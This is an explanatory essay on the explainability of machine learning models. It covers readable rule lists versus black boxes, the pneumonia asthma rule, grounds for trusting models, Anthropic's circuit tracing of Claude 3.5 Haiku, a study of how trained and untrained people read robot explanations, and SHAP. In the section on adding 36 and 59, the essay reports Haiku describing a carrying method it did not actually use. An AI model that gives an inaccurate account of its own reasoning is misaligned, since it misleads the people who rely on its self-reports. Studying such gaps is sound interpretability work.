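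An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores. Their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and they claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model of a nonlinear tool could depend on race even if the tool doesn't.

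Her remedy is to use a readable model from the start. She gives no general definition of readability, because it depends on the subject, but such a model usually has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules. One model of this kind predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
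3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS derived this list of rules from data, though it looks like a police officer's rule of thumb. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a list of three rules that got 33% of cases wrong would score 0.36, beating a list of ten rules that got 30% wrong and scored 0.40.

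Rudin reports that the short list is as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A defendant could check its three rules against his own record in a minute. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, any of which could be entered incorrectly. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

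The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could read the formula if the company published it. Its opacity is therefore the kind Burrell calls secrecy.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia. About one in ten pneumonia patients died. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients, whom doctors could treat at home with antibiotics, so that hospitals could keep their beds for the others. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, recalled in a talk that neural networks were the most accurate of the methods the researchers compared.

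Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them classed patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Because asthmatic patients were at high risk, the hospital treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. They also tended to seek care sooner. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

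The networks had learned from the same records, so they had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it in their weights. The researchers decided the networks were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a kind of linear model, instead.

About twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia with a more flexible kind of readable model. It has this form:

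risk score = constant + f(age) + g(asthma) + … + h(age, cancer) + …

Each term contributes separately to the risk and can follow any curve, which the model learns from the data. A doctor can view each term as a chart. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe the chart for age, where the risk is low and steady for young patients, rises quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. They guess that doctors treat patients less aggressively in their late eighties and make a special effort for centenarians. The chart for asthma again shows a lower risk, and a doctor who sees it can set that term to zero.

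The charts also revealed dangerous patterns that the rules of the 1990s had missed. Patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease seemed to be at lower risk too. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns as well. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find the faults of another, even when both learned from the same data.

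Doctors needed no training in machine learning to see that the asthma rule was dangerous, but they did need to know about asthma. The rule stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows. They might have mistaken a false rule about a little-studied blood protein for a discovery.

### What readability costs

Malioutov's client, an insurer, made the choice that Rudin recommends. According to Nautilus, Malioutov offered the company both his neural network and a rule-based model that he could describe in simple terms. It chose the rules, although they were less accurate and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. This is evidence of what one customer wanted, but not that it chose well. It also doesn't prove that the insurer had to give up any accuracy, because a more accurate readable model might have existed.

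Many researchers assume that a model people can read must be less accurate. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, illustrated the idea with a chart on which neural networks were the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Rudin objects that the chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and age.

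Rudin's most direct evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then explain it. Her team instead built a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. In an earlier project, on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The researchers gained more by reading their results, which exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

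Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Data are limited, so many models often fit them almost equally well. She calls the collection of reasonably accurate models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Finding it can be hard, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. The argument also depends on the set being large, which Rudin suspects is common but does not prove.

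Rudin and Caruana largely agree about tables of meaningful facts. Caruana and colleagues do open their paper by saying that readable models are often significantly less accurate, but they are describing older methods, such as single decision trees. Caruana later wrote that the newer models built from charts appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. The evidence comes mostly from people who build readable models, and Rudin's statement that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box is one researcher's experience. She suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable model was on the same task, which would produce better evidence.

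The remedy works less well when the data are not a table of meaningful facts. A rule can mention income because a loan form has a box for it, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, and a rule about one pixel would mean nothing. Weld and Bansal write that when models have to use millions of features from text, sound or images, readable models perform much worse than neural networks.

Rudin's group has tried to build image networks that are more readable. One of these networks identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of photographs from its training, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network the group developed it from. A user can see that the network matched this throat with a sparrow's throat. But the network learned from data what makes two throats similar, and the user can't read what it learned.

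A large language model is even less like a list of rules. It chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, on any subject its users raise, and no known set of readable rules can do the same. Rudin's argument is still a reason for a bank not to use a language model to decide who gets a loan, because the application form contains meaningful facts that a readable model could use. The argument doesn't help a hospital that wants summaries of patients' letters, or a teacher who has to explain to a class why a chatbot gave a strange answer.

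### Trusting the results

Even if nobody can understand a model, people might still trust it because it works. In a 2015 blog post reported by Nautilus, Lipton suggested that with enormous datasets researchers could "place faith in empirical success". He argued that requiring models to be interpretable could stop them from learning from more facts than any person could consider.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), using the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure how it works. They had good reason to, because they could see that patients improved. London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors into using treatments that didn't work. He concludes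 that when people know little about causes, they should care more about careful tests of accuracy than about explanations.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give this kind of trust a philosophical basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which concerns computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. Someone can know the temperature from a thermometer without knowing why the liquid rises. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

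- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- the record of successes and failures of similar simulations;
- the judgement of experts.

Most of this also applies to neural networks, except for the check on the equations. A weather simulation is supposed to solve known equations, so a programmer can check whether it does. Nobody writes down in advance the equations that a lending network should follow, so people have to rely more on the other kinds of evidence.

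Few non-specialists could assess that evidence themselves. John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they don't have to. If a patient has good reasons to think her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reasons to believe it, even if she has never seen the evidence and couldn't follow it. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He concludes that it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself.

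The comparison with the physicists supports less than it appears to. Every part of their evidence was familiar to at least one of the 99. With a large network, an expert may have good evidence that its answers are usually right even though nobody knows why it gave a particular answer. Hardwig's argument can therefore justify the loan officer in believing that the model is reliable, but not any reason she gives the applicant for the refusal, unless some expert has one to pass on.

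### What tests miss

A model can pass its tests and still fail in use. Weld and Bansal argue that even a perfect score on cases kept out of training wouldn't be enough reason to trust a model. The score may measure the wrong thing, as when a hiring model predicts productivity well but takes no account of the law. Conditions may change after the test. Developers who test repeatedly on the same cases can also be misled by luck. If they try 100 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and each version is really right 80% of the time, the best will typically score about 90%, assuming the versions make their errors independently.

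In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart. According to Nautilus, the circuit did this almost perfectly after the software had rearranged it thousands of times. Some of its components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working properly without them. Thompson discovered that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. When he copied the design to another batch of components or changed the temperature, it failed completely. His original test did not reveal this because he had used only one set of parts at one temperature.

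More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem with the pneumonia models. The test cases came from the same records, in which asthmatic patients had received extra care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes this point and adds that whether a model is correct depends on its use. He calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, presumably because they want to predict outcomes for patients who receive the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs a different prediction.

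London's comparison with medicines is therefore fair only if the tests are comparable. In a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, and count how many in each group recover. An equivalent trial of a pneumonia model would use the model to decide whether some patients went home, leave the decision for the others to their doctors, and compare the deaths in the two groups. Such a trial could have revealed the asthma problem, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone home without treatment, whereas reading the rule revealed it before anyone was hurt.

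Non-specialists also have to decide which experts to believe, and Hardwig's principle requires them to have good reasons for that choice. In Collins's test, judges from outside the field could barely tell the physicists from people who knew much less. Non-specialists can check other things, such as whether the people who tested the model also profit from selling it. Rudin observes that companies that sell predictions are not necessarily responsible for the quality of those predictions. A prisoner may spend extra years in prison because of a typing error in a risk score, without consequences for the company that designed the score.

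Sometimes people can check a prediction for themselves. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality predictions from BreezoMeter's machine learning model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad and people reported that ash had covered their cars. They could reject the prediction without knowing anything about the model or the people who had tested it. If the pollutant had been an invisible gas, they would have had to choose between trusting BreezoMeter's experts and trusting the experts behind the other models.

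## How much training in machine learning helps

Specialists know things about machine learning models that other people don't, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge helps them explain why a model gave a particular answer. If lack of training in machine learning were the only obstacle, specialists would understand the models and would get more out of explanations than other people do.

### What specialists can calculate

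Specialists know the training rule exactly. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one past case is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what really happened. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training then adjusts every weight by one formula:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope for a weight is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together. The researchers choose the step size.

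Take again the borrower who earned 30,000, owed 30,000 and repaid, although the loan network had put the chance at 12%. With a step size of 0.1, the rule changes five of the nine numbers at once and raises the estimate to 29%. The output neuron's weight on h2 and its bias both go from −1 to −0.91. The second hidden unit, which was max(0, x2 − 2), becomes

h2 = max(0, 0.74 x2 − 0.26 x1 − 2.09)

A student could check every digit, but even a specialist who knows precisely how the unit changed may struggle to say what it now measures. The old unit had a plain description, debts above 20,000, whereas bankers have no word for the mixture of debt and income in the new one.

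Specialists can also predict a network's average error with a scaling law. A common form is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the final loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of data. For a language model, D counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many smaller networks. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

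To see how a developer would use the law, suppose E is 1.7, A and B are both 400, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. These values are invented.

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent to guessing among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.68 | 15 tokens |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 2.49 | 12 tokens |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.38 | 11 tokens |

The last column gives the loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser equally uncertain. Multiplying either the number of weights or the amount of data by ten makes training roughly ten times as expensive, so this developer should spend the money on data. The law is valuable quantitative knowledge that a person without training could hardly have worked out.

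But L is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and networks with the same average can behave quite differently. If two lenders' networks each judge 80% of applicants correctly, they can disagree about up to 40% of applicants, because they may make mistakes on different people. Knowing both error rates would not help a loan officer explain why one lender refused an applicant whom the other accepted.

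### Taking one answer apart

Specialists have to look inside the network to find out how a particular answer arises. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to reconstruct a trained network's computations from its weights and activations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published one of the most detailed attempts in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

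The researchers first build a stand-in for the model. Because single neurons rarely match single ideas, they train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the combined output of the model's neurons. The training penalises both inaccuracy and feature activity, so that only about a hundred features respond to each token. The stand-in for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it and deciding what they have in common.

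The stand-in only approximates the original model. For a small test model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add corrections that make the stand-in match the original exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size indicates how much the features fail to capture. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information it carries from one word to another, but do not explain these patterns.

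Researchers can then trace how the features affect one another. A feature's contribution to the next is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. A diagram of all these contributions can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A computer removes the unimportant ones, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the diagram accounted for. The remaining diagram often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand until they have a diagram that a person can understand.

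Finally, the researchers test the diagram on the original model. When they prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, along with a shortcut that bypassed Texas. They then suppressed the model's Texas features and activated its California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas affected the answer, and much better evidence than a plausible label on a feature, which could be wishful thinking.

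### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The same method produced an account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers, and they feed a feature for sums near 92. Other features respond only to the last digits. One of them acts like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

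When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before, which estimate the sum roughly and compute the last digit separately. Haiku's description would therefore have misled someone who wanted to know how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately.

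The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in unexpected places, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Nobody reading the bibliography would guess that the model was doing addition, and neither would a researcher who knew only the training rule.

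A team of researchers needed specialised software and a 30-million-feature stand-in for the model to find out how the model adds numbers, but explaining the result here took three paragraphs and some primary-school arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, explains in a few sentences that one path estimates the answer, another works out the last digit, and the model combines them.

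This explanation is a problem for the argument that listeners without years of training lack the ideas an explanation must rest on. It rests on rough size and last digits, which most listeners learned about as children. They can even use it to make a prediction. If the explanation is right, a rough estimate that is too far off should produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, such as 85, with the last digit still correct. Listeners who can predict this have a small degree of qualitative understanding, and they gained it without learning what a feature is. Discovering and checking the explanation did require training.

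The same division of labour could help a teacher whose class wants to know why a chatbot gave a strange answer. Anthropic found that Haiku has features, active by default, that make it decline to answer. When a prompt names a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features and the model answers. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model consistently claimed that he played chess. Something similar can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. A class could follow this explanation, but the teacher would have to add that it covers some invented answers, in one model, and may not explain the answer the class saw.

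Addition is an easy case, however, because everybody knows the right answer and roughly how to reach it. A listener may need medical training to follow an example from medicine. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked which one further symptom to check. Its answer was "visual disturbances". The diagram showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

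A midwife could judge that account better than most machine learning engineers. Lindsey and colleagues report that in other medical cases the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some sounder than others, and it takes clinical knowledge to tell which are sound. So a machine learning specialist can find a step in the model's computation and still need a clinician without machine learning training to judge whether the step is a good one.

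### A quarter of the prompts

These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. Even for those prompts, they understood only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words took a person a few hours. That is too slow for a bank to explain its refusals this way. At three hours each, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year would need 18 months to study 1,000 short prompts, and could expect satisfying insight into about 250 of them.

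Both figures date from March 2025, and better tools may have improved them since. But they come from the best-equipped specialists of the time, working on a model their own company had built. Even with their training and tools, these specialists could not find a satisfying account for three prompts in four.

The prompts that worked may also over-represent cases where the model uses concepts people already have. A researcher can label a feature only after recognising what its examples have in common. If a model used a concept that nobody had a word for, as Kim and Hewitt expect, the feature would get a vague label or none, and researchers would probably count the diagram as a failure. That would help explain why the successful explanations are easy to tell. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools, but they don't say which concepts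 the tools miss.

Even the people who built Haiku were wrong about how it writes rhyming couplets until an experiment corrected them. They had expected it to choose words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, and they set out to show that it did not plan ahead. When they gave it a first line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". They found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined.

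Opinions about the method's prospects vary, even within a single document. Anthropic calls the findings significant progress and hopes that later versions will help people check whether a model is trustworthy, but says in the same post that its own staff "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Lindsey and colleagues say interpretability has yet to find the right abstractions, and compare it to the descriptive stage of biology, when naturalists collected specimens before they had theories. A year after Anthropic's results, the Barez survey concluded that nobody understands how neural networks work. One can accept that conclusion about whole networks and still accept the account of how a model adds 36 and 59.

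Other specialists (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues), from five organisations including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, have at least been able to replicate and extend the work. That makes it less likely that the diagrams reflect one team's hopes, though teams using the same method can miss the same problems. All the versions begin from a stand-in for the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that a stand-in can produce the right output by a different mechanism.

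### Three robots and a river of lava

Training might still help people read explanations that somebody else has produced. In *The Who in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared people with and without training. The trained group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American public university. The untrained group was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, all of whom reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

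The participants imagined they were stranded on another planet, waiting for robots to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves and differed only in how they explained their actions. One gave reasons in English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced what it was doing, with statements such as "I will stand still." The third displayed five numbers without labels.

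The numbers came from the program that controlled all three robots. It had learned to estimate the future reward from each of five possible actions in each situation, and it took the action with the highest estimate, or value. In the scene above, the robot stood still because that action had the highest value, 2.07. The list showed which action had the highest value but not how the program had arrived at the values.

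After the videos, participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed, and explained each ranking in writing. Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they differed over the other two. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the untrained group, and almost nine times as great on understandability.

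Even so, the students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but they rated it more intelligent. One wrote that they did not understand its method but could see that it used "some mathematical calculations". Others thought they could use the numbers to find and repair faults if they knew what the numbers meant. The untrained participants had no clear favourite for intelligence, but some were impressed because they could not understand the output. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

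Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the students had more of it. That seems right where people took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, since the same program drove all three robots. Otherwise, the conclusion is a little unfair to the students. Several said they could see the mathematics behind the robot's decisions, and they were right, because the numbers were the only one of the three explanations taken directly from the calculation that chose the action. The English reasons that everyone preferred came from a separate system, which produced what a person might have said while making the same moves. The students' mistake was to think they could learn from such numbers why the robot failed.

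The students' training helped them surprisingly little in reading the numbers. Their course had covered the learning method the robots used, and they had already taken exams on it. Yet only a small minority worked out that the five numbers stood for five actions, and even fewer guessed what the values measured. The numbers had no labels, so the task was as much a puzzle as a test of understanding. With labels, many more students might have been able to use what they had learned.

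The study also leaves the main question open, because it measured what people thought of the explanations, not what they learned from them. A student who had worked out what the numbers meant could have predicted every move from the largest one, and a quiz on the robots' next moves would have revealed that advantage. The researchers also did not assign people to the groups at random. People who like numbers may be more likely to take an AI course, so the course may not have caused their faith in numbers. Third-year students may also differ from experienced engineers, who may have learned from their work how little such a printout tells them.

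### Numbers that invite misreading

Experience may not solve the problem, though. Ehsan and colleagues think their result could help explain Kaur and colleagues' 2020 finding that data scientists trust SHAP and similar tools too much. SHAP is a popular method for explaining single decisions. It gives each input a number for its share of the difference between this case and a standard of comparison, usually an average over many cases. A comparison with just one other case shows how the method works and how a competent person can misread it.

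The refused applicant from earlier earns 30,000, owes 30,000 and has a score of −2. Another applicant earns 50,000, owes 20,000 and has a score of 3.5. SHAP divides the difference of −5.5 between income and debts. It switches the inputs from the second applicant's values to the first's, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across those orders. The order makes no difference in this example, so the lower income accounts for −3 and the higher debts for −2.5.

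Someone who earns 30,000 and owes nothing also scores 3.5, so the difference between her score and theirs is again −5.5. But the two incomes are the same, so in this comparison SHAP assigns 0 to income and all −5.5 to debts.

| Compared with someone who | Share of income | Share of debts |
|---|---|---|
| earns 50,000 and owes 20,000 | −3 | −2.5 |
| earns 30,000 and owes nothing | 0 | −5.5 |

Both rows are correct. A data scientist who saw only the second row might report that income played no part in the refusal, even though the applicant would have got her loan with an income of 50,000 and the same debts. Only people who can read the table can make this mistake, and those who read such tables every day may make it because they forget to ask what the comparison was, not because their mathematics is weak.

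In other cases, training helps. Ehsan and colleagues describe research by Passi and Jackson (2018), who observed data scientists and business analysts working with the same system. The analysts took its accuracy score as a measure of whether the system was good or bad, while the data scientists took it as information about the kinds of errors the system made. If a lending model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, the 100 errors might be 95 good borrowers refused and 5 bad loans granted, or the reverse. The accuracy is 90% either way, but the bank loses customers in the first case and money on bad loans in the second.

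A specialist knows to ask for that breakdown, but a manager could learn to ask for it in an afternoon. This suggests that some of the specialist's advantage comes from a few habits rather than years of training. Other skills, such as judging whether a stand-in for a language model is good enough to trust, would take much longer to teach.

### Insiders and outsiders

A company's engineers can also see the model, which its customers can't. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, argues that this advantage is smaller for machine learning than for ordinary software. People write ordinary software line by line, and only experts who know the code can criticise it properly. The weights of a trained model, however, are obscure even to the data scientists who trained it. Their remaining advantage over outsiders is that they know how they collected the data, which model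 they chose and how they set it up.

Outsiders could find out those things if a law required the company to show them. Lo adds that the code for training a model is relatively short and often takes its complicated parts from public libraries, so companies would find it hard to claim that an inspection would expose their secrets. The model's opacity could then lead to more openness about how the company made it. On this argument, people should put most of their effort into such inspections rather than into translating the model's workings into human terms.

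The claim that insiders have no special understanding of the weights is most convincing when people have only a bare list of them, and less convincing when they have tools to study them. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers knew how Haiku added 36 and 59, but its customers could not have found out, because the company doesn't publish the weights. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the same kind of diagram from popular models whose weights are public. Outsiders could then investigate those models as well as most insiders could. That fits Lo's condition of equal access, but it also shows that studying the inside of a model can be worthwhile, which Lo doubted.

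These outsiders were mostly specialists, too. Equal access would help a refused applicant less, since they could download the software and all the weights and understand no more than before. Lo's argument is about the gap between people who work for the company and people who don't. The gap between people with and without training stays about the same, except that the trained people know less than the others had supposed.

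Inspecting the data may also be harder than Lo expects. A few people could read at least a sample of the records used to train a pneumonia model or a lending model. But if a language model learned from 10 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read them all. An auditor would need software to search the text and specialists to run it.

For smaller models, though, the facts that Lo wants companies to disclose are often the ones non-specialists can use. Asthmatic patients had received extra treatment, and the friendly tanks had stood in the sun. An engineer could study the network's weights for months without suspecting either fact. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe how projects go wrong when engineers hand over a ranked list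 of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The clinicians or road-safety managers who receive the list want to know whether they can trust the data in all conditions, and how the prediction would change if they changed something. Paterakis and colleagues draw partly on their own projects, and some of them work for a company that sells automated machine learning, so they have an interest in finding a gap that software could fill. Still, they place part of the ignorance with the engineers, who can read the charts easily but often don't know enough about roads or patients to see which question the charts leave unanswered.

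## Whether an account in words can be true to the mathematics

An engineer who has found the right question still has to answer it in words, but the model consists only of numbers. Physicists have the same difficulty with equations, and philosophers have asked what understanding a theory requires beyond being able to calculate with it. De Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". De Regt restates this test in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017).

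A physicist passes this test for the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. If someone heats a sealed can on a stove, she can tell without an equation that the pressure will rise, though not by how much. She knows that heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

Whether a theory passes depends on people's skills and can change over time. A loan officer or a borrower could therefore pass in principle, although de Regt and Dieks had scientists in mind and a trained model is not a theory. For a lending model, the characteristic consequences would include who tends to get a loan and what tends to change the decision. The physicist works from a picture of molecules that she has used for years, but the borrower has only the sentence the bank gives her and can pass only if it leads her to the right conclusions.

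### The loan network in sentences

The loan network's score is −1 + 1.5 × max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x2 − 2), where x1 is income and x2 is debts, both in tens of thousands. The refused applicant earns 30,000 and owes 30,000. Two changes of the same size would have affected her differently:

| Change | Score | Chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% | Refused |
| 10,000 less debt | 0.5 | 62% | Granted |
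| 10,000 more income | −0.5 | 38% | Refused |

A loan officer can tell a rejected applicant that "owing 10,000 less would have got you the loan", and this is exactly true. "Earning 10,000 more would have got you the loan" sounds just as plausible but is false. Owing less would widen the gap between her income and her debts and also remove the model's penalty for owing more than 20,000, while earning more would only widen the gap.

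Suppose the bank now prints a general version on a leaflet, saying "Paying off debt raises your chance." Another applicant earns 5,000 and owes 20,000, and the network gives him a 27% chance. He pays off 10,000 and applies again, but his score stays at −1, so his chance is still 27%. He owed more than he earned both times, so he had no surplus of income over debt to increase, and he never owed more than 20,000, so there was no penalty to remove.

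The leaflet is right about most people. If incomes ranged evenly up to 50,000 and debts ranged evenly from 10,000 to 50,000, paying off 10,000 of debt would improve the chances of 39 in 40 applicants. But the exceptions would all earn less than 10,000. A bank that checked only how often its leaflet was right would not notice that the applicants it misled were all among the poorest.

The bank could make the sentence exact by adding conditions: "Paying off debt raises your chance if you owe more than 20,000 now, or if you will owe less than you earn afterwards." This is true of every applicant, but it takes 23 words instead of six. Or the bank could make a weaker claim: "Paying off debt never lowers your chance." This has seven words and no exceptions, but it wouldn't help the man who earns 5,000 decide whether to pay.

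The conditions come from the hidden units. Each unit switches on at some point, and the effect of a change depends on which units are on. Two units give four kinds of applicant. The table shows how much each change adds to the score, provided the applicant stays in the same row:

| Applicant | 10,000 more income | 10,000 less debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earns more than she owes, and owes over 20,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
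| Earns more than she owes, and owes under 20,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Owes more than she earns, and owes over 20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Owes more than she earns, and owes under 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

A short sentence about the effect of debt can be exactly true within one row and false in the next. The table grows quickly with more hidden units. On a chart of income against debts, each unit switches on along a straight line, and a new line can cross all the earlier ones. A single layer of n units can divide the chart into as many as 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 areas, which is 56 for 10 units and 5,051 for 100. If the form asked for 20 numbers instead of two, 100 units could produce about 7 × 10^20 kinds of applicant. These are upper limits, and many rows would contain no real people or give almost the same advice as others. But to state the exact conditions for its leaflet, a bank would have to find out which rows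 mattered.

A better sentence for the small network describes what its units compute instead of what follows from them: "We count what would be left of your income if you paid off your debts, and mark you down for owing more than 20,000." The man who earns 5,000 can tell from this that paying off half his debt won't help, because nothing would be left of his income whether he owed 20,000 or 10,000, and neither amount is over the limit. He has recognised a consequence of the model without calculating, which is what de Regt and Dieks ask of a scientist. He still can't tell how much anyone needs to earn, because the sentence omits the weights.

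A non-specialist can meet the test for this network, but only because both hidden units compute things people already have words for. A single training step turned one of them into a mixture of debt and income that has no name. The sentence would then be an approximation, and someone would have to find out which people it was wrong about.

### Readable or complete

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes a conflict between making an explanation interpretable and making it complete. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses words that mean something to them. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system accurately, and more complete if people can use it to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Printing all the weights and operations of a neural network always gives a perfectly complete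 explanation. For ResNet, a widely used image network, that would mean about 50 million weights and about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image.

Gilpin and colleagues say that it is difficult to achieve both aims at once. The loan sentences support this, but they also show that completeness depends on more than length. The sentence about what the units compute is about as long as the exact sentence about paying off debt, but it is more complete because it also covers income. The claim that paying off debt never lowers anyone's chance is perfectly accurate, but it lets people predict very little. It is therefore easier to make an explanation true than to make it complete, because the explainer can always make a weaker claim.

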